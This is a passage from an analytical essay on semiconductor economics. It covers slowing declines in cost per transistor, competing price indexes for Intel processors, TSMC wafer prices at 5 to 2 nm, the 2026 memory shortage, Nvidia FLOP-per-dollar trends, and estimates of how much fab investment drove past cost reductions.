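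Electron beams can also draw very fine patterns, and chip makers use them to produce masks. The LessWrong commenter considered electron beams many orders of magnitude too slow for wafers. Each spot needs many electrons, because random variation in how many arrive would blur the pattern if there were only a few. Using many beams at once would save time, but electrons repel one another, so beams that are too close together bend off course.

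### Small fabs for small batches

Some groups are trying to build much smaller fabs. *Nanomodular Electronics* (Filler and Reinhardt, 2023) proposed a "fab in a box" that would print ready-made transistors from an ink and then draw the wires between them. The project aimed to wire circuits of about 10,000 components in under ten minutes, with the performance of the 180 nm node from around 2000. An advanced processor has over a million times as many components. The first transistors for the ink would still come from conventional wafers.

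Conventional fabs for such old nodes are already cheap. Filler and Reinhardt estimate that a new 180 nm fab costs about $100 million and a 5 nm fab about $10 billion. So a company with little capital can make chips today if it gives up most of the progress since 2000.

Fab2, formerly called Atomic Semi, wants to mass-produce compact fabs in Texas. Reyes argues in *Jim Keller's Fab2 Wants to Print Them by the Dozen* that these fabs would mainly save time. A start-up that tries five versions of a chip at a conventional manufacturer spends about $1 million on salaries and waiting, and a small fab could shorten the process from years to weeks. Faster trials could improve chip designs and so provide more computing per dollar. But a designer who needs ten prototype wafers can pay many times the usual price for each, while an AI company that needs tens of thousands cannot.

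## Is the cost per transistor still falling?

Transistors are still getting cheaper, but very slowly. Their cost fell by 20–30% a year for most of the industry's history. It fell by only about 3% a year from the 5 nm node in 2020 to the 2 nm node in 2025, before adjusting for inflation, and it may have risen on large AI chips. The amount of arithmetic a dollar buys has still grown by about 30% a year. Designers get more arithmetic out of each transistor, and silicon accounts for only a few per cent of the price of an AI chip.

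### The long decline

The economist Flamm (2004), in *Moore’s Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, explained the decline with an identity that amounts to

cost per transistor = cost of processing a square millimetre of working silicon × area per transistor.

Until the mid-1990s a new node arrived about every three years and halved the area per transistor. Wafers became more expensive to process, but they became larger and their yields improved, so a square millimetre of working silicon cost about the same as before. The cost per transistor therefore halved every three years, a fall of 21% a year. When nodes began to arrive every two years, the same reasoning implies a fall of 29% a year.

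Selling prices fell even faster. Economists usually adjust chip prices for quality, so a better chip at the same price counts as a price cut. On this measure, memory chips and microprocessors both became about 30% cheaper each year between 1974 and 1995, partly because designers packed memory cells more tightly than finer lines alone allowed. In the late 1990s the annual decline passed 60%. Flamm attributed much of this to competition and swings in demand, and thought the technology could sustain only a little over 40%.

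All the main series have slowed since then. These rates come from Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore’s Law*:

| Series | What it measures | Earlier change per year | Later change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM, the main type of computer memory | Selling price | −46% (1995–1999) | +2% (2011–2016) |
| Microprocessors, official US index | Selling price | −50% (1995–1999) | −3% (2011–2015) |
| Wafers made to other firms' designs | Quality-adjusted price | −16% (2004–2005) | −8% (2009–2010) |
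| Intel's transistors, as presented in 2012 | Manufacturing cost | −30% (2004–2006) | −18% (2010–2012) |
| Intel's transistors, as presented in 2015 | Manufacturing cost | −16% (2004–2006) | −13% (2010–2012) |

The later DRAM figure covers Korean exports only, but Korean companies made most of the world's DRAM.

The last two rows both cover Intel in the same years, but use the very different figures it showed shareholders in 2012 and 2015. Flamm thinks Intel probably changed its definition, from counting the transistors on its actual chips to using the density its design rules would allow in theory.

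The 2015 version also separates the two factors in the identity. Between 2002 and 2014, the area per transistor shrank more than 20-fold, while the cost of processing a square millimetre rose 2.5-fold, so the cost per transistor fell by about 17% a year. In the past, switching to larger wafers had brought the processing cost back down, but the planned 450-millimetre wafer was never introduced.

Delays between nodes also slow the annual fall in cost per transistor. Intel forecast in 2015 that its 10 nm node would make transistors 41% cheaper, or about 16% a year over the expected three years. The node took more than five years, so by Flamm's calculation the same saving came to less than 10% a year.

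### Two readings of Intel's prices

Economists agree that processor prices fell very quickly until about 2004, but they disagree about what happened next. The official US index is thought to have used the matched-model method, which follows the price of each chip model over time. Suppose Intel sells a chip for $300 and then launches one twice as fast, also for $300. The index records a 50% fall if Intel cuts the old chip's price to $150, but no change if Intel leaves it at $300, even though a dollar now buys twice the speed either way.

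Intel did begin to leave its old prices unchanged. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, therefore built a hedonic index, which uses a statistical model of how price depends on quality to estimate what a chip of constant quality would cost each year. Their index fell by 43% a year from 2008 to 2013, compared with 8% for the official one. They argued that the official method had probably been biased since the early 2000s, when they first saw Intel's posted prices becoming stickier.

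Flamm used the same Intel price lists and got almost the opposite result. His hedonic index fell by about 50% a year from 2001 to 2004 but only 3.5% a year from 2010 to 2014. The two studies differ in three main ways:

- Byrne and colleagues used only chips with published benchmark scores, while Flamm used all of Intel's desktop processors.
- They used prices from a chip's first year on sale, in case Intel later gave secret discounts. Flamm used every price list.
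- They measured quality by benchmark performance alone. Flamm included clock speed, number of cores, memory, power use and other features.

Flamm attributes most of the disagreement to how quality is measured. Some features raise the cost and price of a chip by more than its benchmark score reflects, and leaving them out can distort the estimated trend. He demonstrated this on ten million simulated chip sales in which the true quality-adjusted price fell by $10. A model that included only each chip's speed estimated a fall of $75. He also cites a 2017 study by Sawyer and So, who found rapid price declines like those of Byrne and colleagues when they used benchmark scores alone, and much slower declines when they added other features.

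The secret discounts are harder to rule out because Intel doesn't publish what large customers pay. Flamm compared list prices with retail prices for 163 processors and found that the relationship did not change after 2006. This is indirect evidence against the idea that list prices had stopped tracking real ones. According to Newswise, Byrne and colleagues acknowledged a puzzle in their own results. If processors were getting cheaper so quickly, computers should have been too, but the official price index for computers was falling slowly.

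Processor performance gives a rough check on both estimates. Flamm found that Intel's desktop processors improved on standard benchmarks by around 60% a year in the late 1990s, but by only 17–25% a year between 2005 and 2016. If the price of a typical processor stayed constant, the price of a given amount of performance fell by 15–20% a year in the later period. That is well above Flamm's 3.5% and well below the 43% of Byrne and colleagues. Intel was trying to raise its average price after 2010, so the true rate of decline was probably a little lower.

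Neither index measures the cost of making a transistor. Intel set out to increase its profit margins around 2010, when its rival AMD was weak, and higher margins slow the fall in prices even if manufacturing costs keep dropping. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel warned in 2006 against inferring the pace of technological progress from chip prices, even over fairly long periods.

### Did the decline stop at 28 nm?

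*Is the cost reduction associated with IC scaling over?* (Or-Bach, July 2012) included a chart from the consultancy IBS in which each new node saved less than the one before. At 20 nm, transistors might even cost more than at 28 nm. Or-Bach runs MonolithIC 3D, a company that promotes stacking transistors as an alternative to shrinking them, so he had an interest in the conclusion. But chip designers were complaining too. Nvidia and AMD skipped 20 nm and didn't move to a new node until five years after their first 28 nm graphics chips. A Samsung manager said in 2015 that the cost per transistor had risen at 14 nm.

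Intel disagreed. In a 2015 speech described in Or-Bach (2015), *Intel -- The Litmus Test*, Intel's Vivek Singh showed the cost per transistor falling in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and slightly faster at 14 and 10 nm. Intel had heavily revised this same series, and the 10 nm figure was a forecast for a node that arrived years late.

Both sides could be partly right because they probably counted different costs. Flamm suggests that the pessimistic charts included the fixed costs of designing a chip and making its masks, which a manufacturer's own figures leave out. A set of masks cost $450,000–700,000 at the 130 nm node and $10–18 million at 14 nm. A 14 nm set adds $2,000–3,600 to the cost of each wafer if it is used for 5,000 wafers, but less than $40 if it is used for 500,000. Processing each wafer costs roughly $6,000–10,000. Intel made hundreds of millions of processors a year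 from a few designs, so its transistors could keep getting cheaper while those of smaller companies did not.

Milind Shah of Google made the same claim in December 2023, telling an engineering conference that the usual 30% saving per node had stopped at 28 nm and that transistor costs had been flat since. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, Shah's figures showed a slight rise in the cost of 100 million logic gates since 2012. Or-Bach presented Shah's talk as confirmation of his own forecast.

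Wafer prices suggest that the cost per transistor is still falling, but more slowly. A reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's wafer pricing now $18,000 for a 3nm wafer* wrote that the price of a wafer had roughly tripled since 28 nm, while density had risen from 14 million to 300 million transistors per square millimetre. Those figures imply that the cost per transistor fell by a factor of seven in ten years, or 18% a year. This overstates the fall, because 14 million is typical of real 28 nm chips, while 300 million is the theoretical maximum for a 3 nm process.

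Comparing two real chips avoids the problem. Nvidia's largest 28 nm graphics chip, from 2015, had 8 billion transistors on 601 square millimetres, or 13 million per square millimetre. Its H100, made on a 4 nm process in 2022, has 98 million per square millimetre. Density rose 7.4-fold while the price of a wafer rose at least threefold, so the cost per transistor fell by a factor of at most 2.5 in seven years, or at most 12% a year.

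Newer nodes also reduced the cost per transistor by less. TechPowerUp reported estimates that a 10 nm wafer cost $5,992 and a 5 nm wafer, with 3.3 times the density, cost $16,988. On those figures, the cost per transistor fell by only 14% in about three years. TechPowerUp took them as evidence that TSMC was keeping up with Moore's law, which is true of density but not of cost. SemiAnalysis estimated that one version of TSMC's next process, 3 nm, would be about 56% denser and cost about 35% more. It called the resulting saving of around 15% per transistor the weakest of any major process in over 50 years.

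### Wafers at 5, 3 and 2 nm

A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. Ignoring the partial chips around its edge, the cost to a buyer is

cost per billion transistors = wafer price / (70,700 × billions of transistors per square millimetre × yield).

TSMC doesn't publish its wafer prices, so estimates vary. TechPowerUp gives $18,000 for a 4 nm-class wafer (part of the 5 nm family), with an expected rise to about $20,000. For 3 nm, TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) cites one report of about $20,000 and another of $25,000–27,000. Most reports give about $30,000 for 2 nm, including 董's *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？* (August 2026). The densities in the table are estimates from the website Live in the Future, and the 80% yield is an assumption.

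| | 5 nm | 3 nm, lower price | 3 nm, higher price | 2 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a wafer | $18,000 | $20,000 | $26,000 | $30,000 |
| Transistors per square millimetre | 171 million | 292 million | 292 million | 359 million |
| Cost per billion working transistors | $1.86 | $1.21 | $1.58 | $1.48 |

Whether transistors became cheaper at 2 nm depends on what a 3 nm wafer costs. The 2 nm node is 23% denser than the 3 nm node, so its transistors are cheaper only if its wafers cost less than 23% more. If 3 nm wafers cost $20,000, transistors became 22% more expensive, which Live in the Future reports as the end of a 60-year trend. If they cost $26,000, transistors became 6% cheaper. The higher price seems more likely for current wafers, since both TrendForce's supply-chain report and the August 2026 report put the price of 2 nm wafers only 10–20% above that of 3 nm wafers.

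A lower yield at 2 nm than at 3 nm could still reverse this result. Overclock3D's *TSMC 2nm yields push past 90% as wafer costs reach $30,000* reports yields above 90%, but those are for small memory test chips. If a commercial chip had a yield of 70% at 2 nm and 80% at 3 nm, its transistors would cost $1.69 per billion at 2 nm, which is more than they would cost at either 3 nm price.

The change from 5 nm to 2 nm is easier to estimate because it doesn't depend on the 3 nm price. *TSMC's Estimated Wafer Prices Revealed* (Tom's Hardware) gives a price of almost $17,000 for a 5 nm wafer in 2020, or $1.76 per billion transistors. The 2 nm figure is $1.48, so the cost fell by 16% in about five years, or a little over 3% a year. US consumer prices rose by about a quarter over the same period, so the fall after inflation was about a third, or 7–8% a year. That is still a small fraction of the old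 rates, which would be even higher if they were adjusted for inflation too.

These are the prices TSMC charges its customers, which include a large profit. Capital costs exclude that profit, so they provide a check. Creative Strategies' estimates of the cost of fab capacity, spread over five years, come to about $5,300 per wafer at 5 nm and $9,700 at 2 nm. The capital cost per billion working transistors therefore fell from about $0.55 to $0.48, or 14%, almost the same as the fall in price.

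The cost trend is worse for large AI chips. Creative Strategies modelled a large single-piece AI chip and estimated that a billion transistors cost about $5.40 to manufacture at 5 nm and will cost about $11 at A16, TSMC's node after 2 nm. It is more confident in the upward trend than in the exact figures. Its costs are higher than those in the table partly because large chips waste more silicon at the wafer's edge and suffer more from defects, and because real chips never reach the densities that manufacturers advertise.

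Density also improves less for a whole chip than for its logic, because not every part of a chip shrinks. The on-chip memory cells in one version of TSMC's 3 nm process are the same size as at 5 nm, according to SemiAnalysis. Suppose half the area of a 5 nm chip holds logic, which becomes 1.7 times denser at 3 nm, and the other half holds memory and connections that don't shrink. The new chip needs 0.5/1.7 + 0.5 = 79% of the old area, so its density rises by only 26%. If its wafers cost $26,000 instead of $18,000, the average transistor costs 15% more, although logic transistors cost less.

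### Memory prices and the shortage of 2026

Memory was long the best example of falling costs. DRAM prices per bit fell by as much as 30–35% a year for several decades, according to McKinsey. But they rose steeply in 2026. Memory revenue is on course to be about 4.5 times its 2025 level, so if makers ship 20–40% more memory than in 2025, the average price per bit will have more than tripled. That would reverse three or four years of decline at the old rate.

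But the cost of making memory didn't triple. Suppose a chip costs $4 to make and normally sells for $5. If orders from AI companies push the price to $18, the chip still costs $4 to make, so the maker earns $14 on it instead of $1. The high price is a reason to build more fabs, and once they open, competition should bring the price back towards cost. In a glut, the price can fall below cost for a while.

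Something similar happened in the 1990s. Between 1991 and 1995, a boom in personal computers held the fall in DRAM prices to 12% a year, by Flamm's figures. Over the next three years, prices fell by 64% a year. The average decline over the whole period was 38% a year, close to the historical trend. Anyone judging the technology by its prices would have concluded in 1995 that progress had almost stopped, and in 1998 that it had never been faster.

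Shortages are now raising processor wafer prices too. TSMC raised some 3 nm prices by up to 15% in mid-2026 and plans to add another 5–10% on advanced nodes by early 2027, according to 董. Shilov's *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (2026) describes a further premium of 10–15% for customers who want extra capacity for high-performance chips. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reports that some chip designers should expect increases of over 20%.

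Some of this reflects higher manufacturing costs. But TSMC also plans to charge up to 10% more for chips at nodes from 12 to 28 nm, where most of the equipment is old enough to have been written off, so those increases have little to do with the cost of new fabs. If 2 nm wafers rise to $33,000 in 2027, buyers will pay $1.63 per billion transistors, and about half of the saving since 2020 will be gone, at least until supply catches up.

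### Why arithmetic per dollar keeps improving

AI forecasts depend on FLOP per dollar, which has improved much faster than the cost per transistor. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI found in 2022 that FLOP per dollar had doubled about every 2.5 years across 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that it was improving by around 30% a year for AI hardware, doubling every 2.6 years. Both doubling times are close to the 2.5 years that Cotra assumed and shorter than Barnett's 3.5. The estimates predate the shortages of 2026, which have probably slowed the improvement for now.

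Three generations of Nvidia's data-centre chips show where the gains come from. The prices are rough, because Nvidia doesn't publish them.

| | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node | 7 nm | 4 nm | 4 nm |
| Transistors | 54 billion | 80 billion | 208 billion |
| Rough price | $12,000 | $28,000 | $35,000 |
| 16-bit arithmetic, trillion FLOP per second | 312 | 989 | 2,250 |
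| The same, per billion transistors | 5.8 | 12.4 | 10.8 |
| 16-bit arithmetic per dollar (A100 = 100) | 100 | 136 | 247 |
| Arithmetic per dollar in the smallest format (A100 = 100) | 100 | 272 | 989 |

In four years, the amount of 16-bit arithmetic a dollar buys rose about 2.5-fold, or 25% a year. Transistors per dollar rose only 1.3-fold. The rest of the gain came from architecture, the way designers arrange and use transistors, which raised arithmetic per transistor 1.9-fold.

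Architecture can improve AI performance so much because the work is easy to divide. After about 2004, chip makers could no longer raise clock speeds much, so they used additional transistors to build more processing units on each chip. Most software is hard to split among many units, but AI models spend most of their time multiplying large grids of numbers, and thousands of units can each handle part of a grid. So Nvidia devotes much of its silicon to circuits that do little except multiply and add, and one instruction can trigger hundreds of operations.

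Smaller number formats add another large gain. Multiplying two four-digit numbers by hand takes about four times as many steps as multiplying two two-digit numbers, and circuits benefit similarly from shorter numbers. The A100's smallest floating-point format for AI work has 16 bits, the H100's has 8 and the B200's has 4. If operations in all formats count equally, arithmetic per dollar rose almost tenfold in four years, or 77% a year. But a 4-bit operation is less precise and so less useful, particularly for training, and a format cannot shrink below one bit. Designers have already used up most of this gain, so a forecast that extends the trend for decades would overstate future progress.

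The B200 improved on the H100 without a major new node, and despite doing slightly less 16-bit arithmetic per transistor. Nvidia put 2.6 times as many transistors in the package and charged only about 25% more, which it could do because silicon is a small part of the price. At $5.40 per billion transistors, the silicon in a B200 costs about $1,100, or 3% of what a buyer pays. Even at the $11 that Creative Strategies estimates for A16, it would cost $2,300. Most of the rest of the price covers memory, packaging, research and profit.

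Expensive transistors therefore take a long time to affect FLOP per dollar, but lower margins can offset their cost for only a limited time. Creative Strategies puts gross margins on AI processors in the mid-70s per cent, so a chip sells for about four times what it costs to make. If competition drove the price down to that cost, FLOP per dollar would quadruple, equal to about five years of progress at the recent rate.

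## How much of the past fall in transistor cost came from fab investment?

More expensive fabs probably account for between a fifth and three-fifths of the past fall in cost per transistor, though this range is a judgement. Industry accounts show clearly that denser chips made transistors cheaper, even though silicon became more expensive to process. They can't show how dense chips would have become if fabs had stayed cheap, because finer features nearly always came with more expensive machines.

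### Density and the cost of silicon

Flamm's identity for transistor costs, with yield as a separate term, is:

cost per transistor = cost of processing a square millimetre of silicon / (transistors per square millimetre × yield).

Cost per transistor is the cost of a processed wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. A more expensive fab raises the cost of each wafer, so it can make transistors cheaper only by raising density or yield.

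Intel's 2015 figures, as Flamm reports them, show how the two effects balanced over a decade. The table sets every value to 1 at the 130 nm node.

| | 2002 (130 nm) | 2012 (22 nm) | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of processing a square millimetre | 1 | 1.93 | +7% |
| Area per transistor | 1 | 0.09 | −21% |
| Cost per transistor | 1 | 0.18 | −16% |

From 2002 to 2012, transistor density rose 11-fold, while the cost of processing a given area almost doubled. The cost of a transistor fell 82%, but without the rise in density it would have risen 93%.

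Flamm was puzzled that the area per transistor shrank by the same 38% at every node, which looks more like an assumed trend than an average of real chips. But older industry-wide figures show a similar pattern. Between 1983 and 1998, the cost of processing a square centimetre rose by 5.5% a year, and density doubled about every three years. At those rates, density rises about tenfold in ten years while the processing cost per square centimetre rises 1.7-fold, before counting any improvement in yield.

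### Where the density came from

Moore attributed only 5 of the 16 doublings in components per chip by 1975 to finer lines. He attributed 4.3 to larger chips and the other 6.7 to "circuit and device cleverness". Examples of the latter include better ways of isolating neighbouring devices, which freed unused space, and a newer type of circuit called MOS, which allowed tighter packing.

In 1975 Moore credited about half of the growth to larger chips and finer lines together. In 1995 he said that his chart had shown about 60%, but that the data had not seemed good enough to insist on that figure.

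Larger chips contributed less to the fall in transistor cost than to the growth in transistors per chip, because they also use more silicon. They saved money in 1965, when the package cost more than the silicon inside it and extra components could share one package. Flamm pointed out in 2004 that by 1975 most of the cost came from processing the silicon. Excluding the growth in chip size leaves 11.7 doublings, more than half of which came from cleverness.

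Memory designers kept finding such tricks after Moore thought they had almost run out. Each new generation of DRAM chip held four times as much memory, and each new node halved the area per component, so Flamm calculated that chips would have doubled in size each generation with finer lines alone. They grew only about 1.4-fold. From the late 1980s, designers built memory cells in three dimensions, and extra layers of wiring let them pack components more closely. Finer lines alone would have made memory 21% cheaper each year. The actual decline was 30% a year, so design accounted for about a third of it.

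The finer lines of a new node should have halved the area per transistor, but the area in Intel's processors shrank by only 38%, mainly because the wiring between transistors became more complex.

Better layouts depend more on engineers than on expensive fabs, so this part of the gain might have happened even if fab spending had been limited. But some layouts also depend on fab equipment. A three-dimensional memory cell, for example, needs machines that can etch deep holes and coat their walls evenly.

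### What kept silicon affordable

In the 2002 paper *Long-Term Productivity Mechanisms of the Semiconductor Industry*, Goodall, Fandel and Huff of SEMATECH, a research consortium of chip makers, studied the other part of the identity, the cost of processing silicon. They credited almost all of the growth in density to lithography and to matching improvements in etching, deposition and measurement. They wrote that cheaper transistors also required processing costs to stay relatively stable.

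Equipment depreciation made up 35–40% of the cost of processing a square centimetre. The rest went on materials, blank wafers, maintenance, floor space and staff. Two things had kept the total down:

- Higher yields were a major source of savings in the 1960s and 1970s. By the mid-1970s, yields in volume production were already high enough that further gains were small.
- Larger wafers spread the cost of each step over more chips. Doubling the area of a wafer raised the cost of a set of tools by only 30–40%, which cut the cost per square centimetre by 30–50%. Averaged over the years between changes in wafer size, the saving was about 4% a year.

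Goodall and colleagues warned that neither improvements in yield and equipment use nor increases in wafer size could continue indefinitely. Yield and equipment use can't exceed 100%, and moving to a larger wafer took several years and billions of dollars.

Better manufacturing may even have made silicon cheaper to process for a time. DRAM prices fell by 37% a year between 1975 and 1985, faster than finer lines and better layouts can explain. Flamm suggests that Japanese companies had lowered their processing costs, partly through research they funded jointly with their government.

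Moore told an industry planning meeting that growth would not suffer as long as the cost per function fell by at least 30% with every doubling of transistors. Hutcheson, in *Moore's Law 101*, used this rule of thumb to calculate how much processing costs could rise. If a chip has twice as many transistors and each costs 70% as much as before, the whole chip costs 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 times as much. So the cost of a given area of silicon, including fabs, materials and labour, can rise by up to 40% each time density doubles.

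The same arithmetic explains how depreciation per transistor could fall while fabs became more expensive. If a new fab adds 40% more depreciation to each wafer but prints twice as many transistors on it, depreciation per transistor falls by 30%. Intel's processing cost rose by about 14% per node between 2002 and 2012, well within that 40% limit. More recently, density slightly more than doubled between TSMC's 5 nm and 2 nm nodes, so wafer prices could have risen by a little over 40% with the same 30% fall per transistor, but they rose by about 76%.

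TechInsights' *Rising Wafer Fab Costs and Moore's 2nd Law* (2003) makes the stronger claim that the economics behind rising fab costs made the cost per transistor fall. The arithmetic shows only that expensive fabs are compatible with cheap transistors. Transistors might have become just as cheap if fab costs had risen more slowly.

### New technology inside new machines

The best argument that fab spending played a large role is that new technology comes inside new machines. Staff can run an old lithography machine more skilfully, but to print lines far finer than its optics allow, a company has to buy a newer one.

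Pillai (2013) modeled how companies adopt technology to explain why progress in microprocessors sped up and later slowed between 1971 and 2008, and concluded that much of that progress depended on innovation by equipment makers. In *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002), the National Research Council likewise expected equipment and materials suppliers to provide much of the industry's future technology.

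Nvidia's years at the 28 nm node show how little density improves without new machines. Its GeForce GTX 680, released in 2012, had about 12 million transistors per square millimetre, and its largest 28 nm chip, from 2015, had about 13 million. Density rose by roughly 10% in three years, whereas at Intel's average rate it would have doubled.

However, α, the fab-driven share, depends on what would have happened if fabs had not become more expensive. Chip makers would still have replaced worn-out equipment and built new fabs. Lithography machines might also have improved at a constant price, since televisions and cars have improved for decades without their prices rising a thousandfold.

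The answer depends on whether a constant fab budget pays for continuing improvement. If each level of density has its own price, a company that spends the same amount again gets the same density, and progress stops as soon as budgets stop growing. The LessWrong argument relies on this assumption, because in it each doubling of computing per dollar requires a fab that costs 83% more. But if a constant budget does pay for continuing improvement, progress would slow but not stop if budgets stayed flat.

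### Learning by doing

Another explanation is that yields rise as chip makers learn from practice. As much as 90% of a new chip's early output may be faulty, and experience can bring that below 10%.

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured how much production experience lowered chip makers' costs, using quarterly data on companies' shipments of seven generations of DRAM between 1974 and 1992. Costs fell by about 20% each time a company's cumulative output doubled. A company learned three times as much from making an additional chip as it did when another company made one, and it learned as much from foreign companies as from others in its own country.

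If each doubling of output cuts cost by 20%, raising yield from 10% to 90% takes about ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase in output. This is possible within one generation of memory chips, but learning on one generation did little to lower costs on the next. Irwin and Klenow found such an effect in only two of the seven generations, and it was marginally significant in both. Learning therefore explains the fall in a chip's cost after launch better than it explains the fall in transistor costs over fifty years.

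Suppose, generously, that all experience did carry over. SEMATECH put the industry's long-run revenue growth at about 16% a year. If transistors became 25–30% cheaper each year, the number sold must have grown by about 60% a year, doubling roughly every 18 months. A 20% saving per doubling would lower costs by about 14% a year, around half of the actual decline.

A commonly quoted learning rate of 28% would explain more, but Irwin and Klenow traced it to a 1979 government report that compared the average price of chips with the industry's total output from 1964 to 1975, without controlling for anything else. Savings from finer lines in those years would therefore have counted as learning. Even the 20% figure may be too high. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, another study of DRAM makers, found smaller learning effects after accounting for companies making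 several products at once.

*Moore's Law and Learning by Doing* treats experience as a cause of the long-run trend, with computer makers becoming more efficient as they produce more. If this is right, chip makers needed enough fabs to gain that experience, but each fab did not necessarily have to cost more than the last.

### Research effort

Progress also required far more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

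In a working paper, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb estimated research effort by adding up research spending by 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers, then dividing it by the average income of men with at least a bachelor's degree. This gives the number of skilled workers the money could have hired. By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 7% a year, while the number of transistors on a processor kept growing at about 35% a year.

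The result depends on which spending counts. The narrowest measure covering many companies counts only semiconductor-related research, and it rose eightfold. Spending by Intel and AMD alone rose 352-fold, mostly because they were so small in 1971, when Intel did 0.4% of the industry's research.

These figures can provide a rough estimate of what would have happened without the extra research. Transistor counts doubled almost 22 times while the effort needed to sustain that pace rose 18-fold, so each doubling made further progress about 14% harder. Assume that this difficulty depends on how advanced chips already are, and that progress is otherwise proportional to effort. If effort had stayed at its 1971 level, the fraction of doublings that the industry would still have achieved is

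fraction kept = ln(1 + ln F) / ln F,

where F is the factor by which effort actually rose. With F = 18, the fraction is 47%, so the industry would have achieved about 10 doublings by 2014. Progress would have slowed gradually, to a doubling every eight years or so by the end. The loss is 46% if effort rose eightfold and 67% if it rose 352-fold.

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues show that the measured change in researchers' productivity depends heavily on the assumed effect of an idea. Researchers became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014 if each idea adds a fixed *percentage* to the number of transistors on a chip, but 64,000 times more productive if each idea adds a fixed *number* of transistors. The second figure is so large because chips were gaining over a million times as many transistors each year in 2014 as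 in 1971. Both assumptions fit the same data. If the 64,000-fold increase would have happened anyway, freezing the number of researchers in 1971 would have prevented only about four of the 22 doublings.

A fixed percentage seems more natural for Moore's law, since printing finer lines shrinks every transistor on the chip. But some of the industry's progress also made further research easier. Flamm notes that cheaper computers made it cheaper to model and design the next generation of chips.

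Research and fab spending also overlap, because equipment makers have to recover their research costs from the prices of the machines they sell to fabs. A limit on fab spending would therefore reduce equipment makers' research, but would not directly limit chip makers' own research.

### Why the trends can't separate the causes

Fab costs, research effort and output have all grown roughly exponentially, so any one of them can appear to explain the whole fall in transistor costs. The table shows how much each doubling of a factor would have to lower the cost per transistor if that factor were the only cause. It assumes that transistors became 27.5% cheaper each year.

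| Possible cause | Growth per year | Fall in transistor cost needed per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a leading fab | 17% | 76% |
| Research effort | 7% | 96% |
| Number of transistors made | 60% | 38% |

The growth rates cover somewhat different periods, but even if the periods matched exactly, the data would not show how much of the fall in transistor cost came from fab investment. Each series is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and so is the cost per transistor. Attributing all of the fall to fabs, none of it, or any share in between would therefore fit the data equally well, as would using the calendar year as the only explanatory variable.

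Only departures from the trends, such as years when fab costs stopped rising, can help show how much of the fall in transistor cost came from fab investment. Even these can mislead, because cheaper transistors also lead to higher fab spending. When costs fall, people find new uses for chips, sales grow, and chip makers have more money to invest. A boom in demand can also raise investment and research at the same time.

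Delays also make it harder to estimate how much fab investment contributed. A new process takes years to develop, so a cut in research this year might not slow progress until after fab spending has recovered.

### When costs and progress moved apart

The late 1990s provide the best evidence that progress doesn't always need more expensive fabs. The price of a leading fab stayed at about $2 billion from 1995 to 2003, yet new nodes began to arrive every two years rather than every three. If each level of density required a fab of a set price, progress should have stopped. By Intel's own figures, its transistors became about 35% cheaper each year from 1995 to 2005.

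Flamm credits part of the faster pace to better planning. From 1992 the American industry published a shared roadmap of the technologies each future node would need, so that suppliers could have them ready at the same time. The 250 nm node arrived a year ahead of the 1994 roadmap. SEMATECH, which helped organise this work, started with a budget of $200 million a year, about a tenth of the price of one fab. Competition from Korea and Taiwan also pushed companies to move faster, and Flamm doubts that anyone can separate the two effects.

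Fab money may still have been important during the plateau, when larger wafers and faster tools were also holding costs down. Intel was also catching up with memory makers. By Flamm's comparison, it was three years behind them in reaching a new node in 1991 and drew level only in 1997. Research spending was growing quickly too. Soft Machines cites an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that research effort rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015. The evidence supports a low α for those eight years, but the industry could not have relied on larger wafers and faster tools forever.

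In the bust after 2000, the industry's total capital spending fell by about a third between 2000 and 2005, but Intel kept introducing a new node about every two years until 2014. This suggests that progress at the leading edge does not closely follow total spending. We can learn less from this about the price of a leading fab, which was rising again by then. The number of leading companies was falling, so those that remained could invest heavily even while the industry spent less.

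Companies that stop at an older node might show what happens when one firm's fab costs stop rising. GlobalFoundries gave up its 7 nm process in 2018 but kept making chips at older nodes. Such a company saves money as it writes off its equipment and improves its yields, but both savings run out. It gains little density, as Nvidia's chips at 28 nm showed. According to Flamm, SEMATECH's planners assumed that a fab could move to a newer node at most twice before it became uneconomic and had to close.

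A useful study would follow wafer costs and yields for a decade at a company that has stopped buying advanced machines. It would show how much learning can improve both without finer lines, but it would probably overstate how much a limit on the whole industry's spending would slow progress. When only one company stops buying, equipment makers keep designing advanced machines for its richer competitors. If every customer had a fixed budget, they would have to look for improvements at a constant price.

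The pattern since 2020 has been the opposite of that in the late 1990s. The cost of fab capacity has risen by 12–13% a year, while transistors have become only about 3% cheaper each year. Each step has probably become harder, so the industry has to spend more for a smaller improvement. Without the extra spending, transistor costs would probably have fallen even more slowly.

### An estimate of α

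To estimate α, we need to know how much density growth the industry would have lost if fab costs had not risen. Cheaper fabs would have partly offset this loss, because each square millimetre of silicon would have cost less to process.

Intel's costs from 2002 to 2012 show the size of the offset. US consumer prices rose by about 28% over those years, so after inflation Intel's cost of processing silicon rose by about 4% a year and its cost per transistor fell by about 18% a year. The table shows what would have happened if the processing cost had only kept up with inflation.

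| Share of density growth lost | Yearly fall in cost per transistor, after inflation | α |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | Below zero |
| A quarter | 16% | About 10% |
| Half | 11% | About 40% |
| Three quarters | 6% | About 70% |
| All | 0% | 100% |

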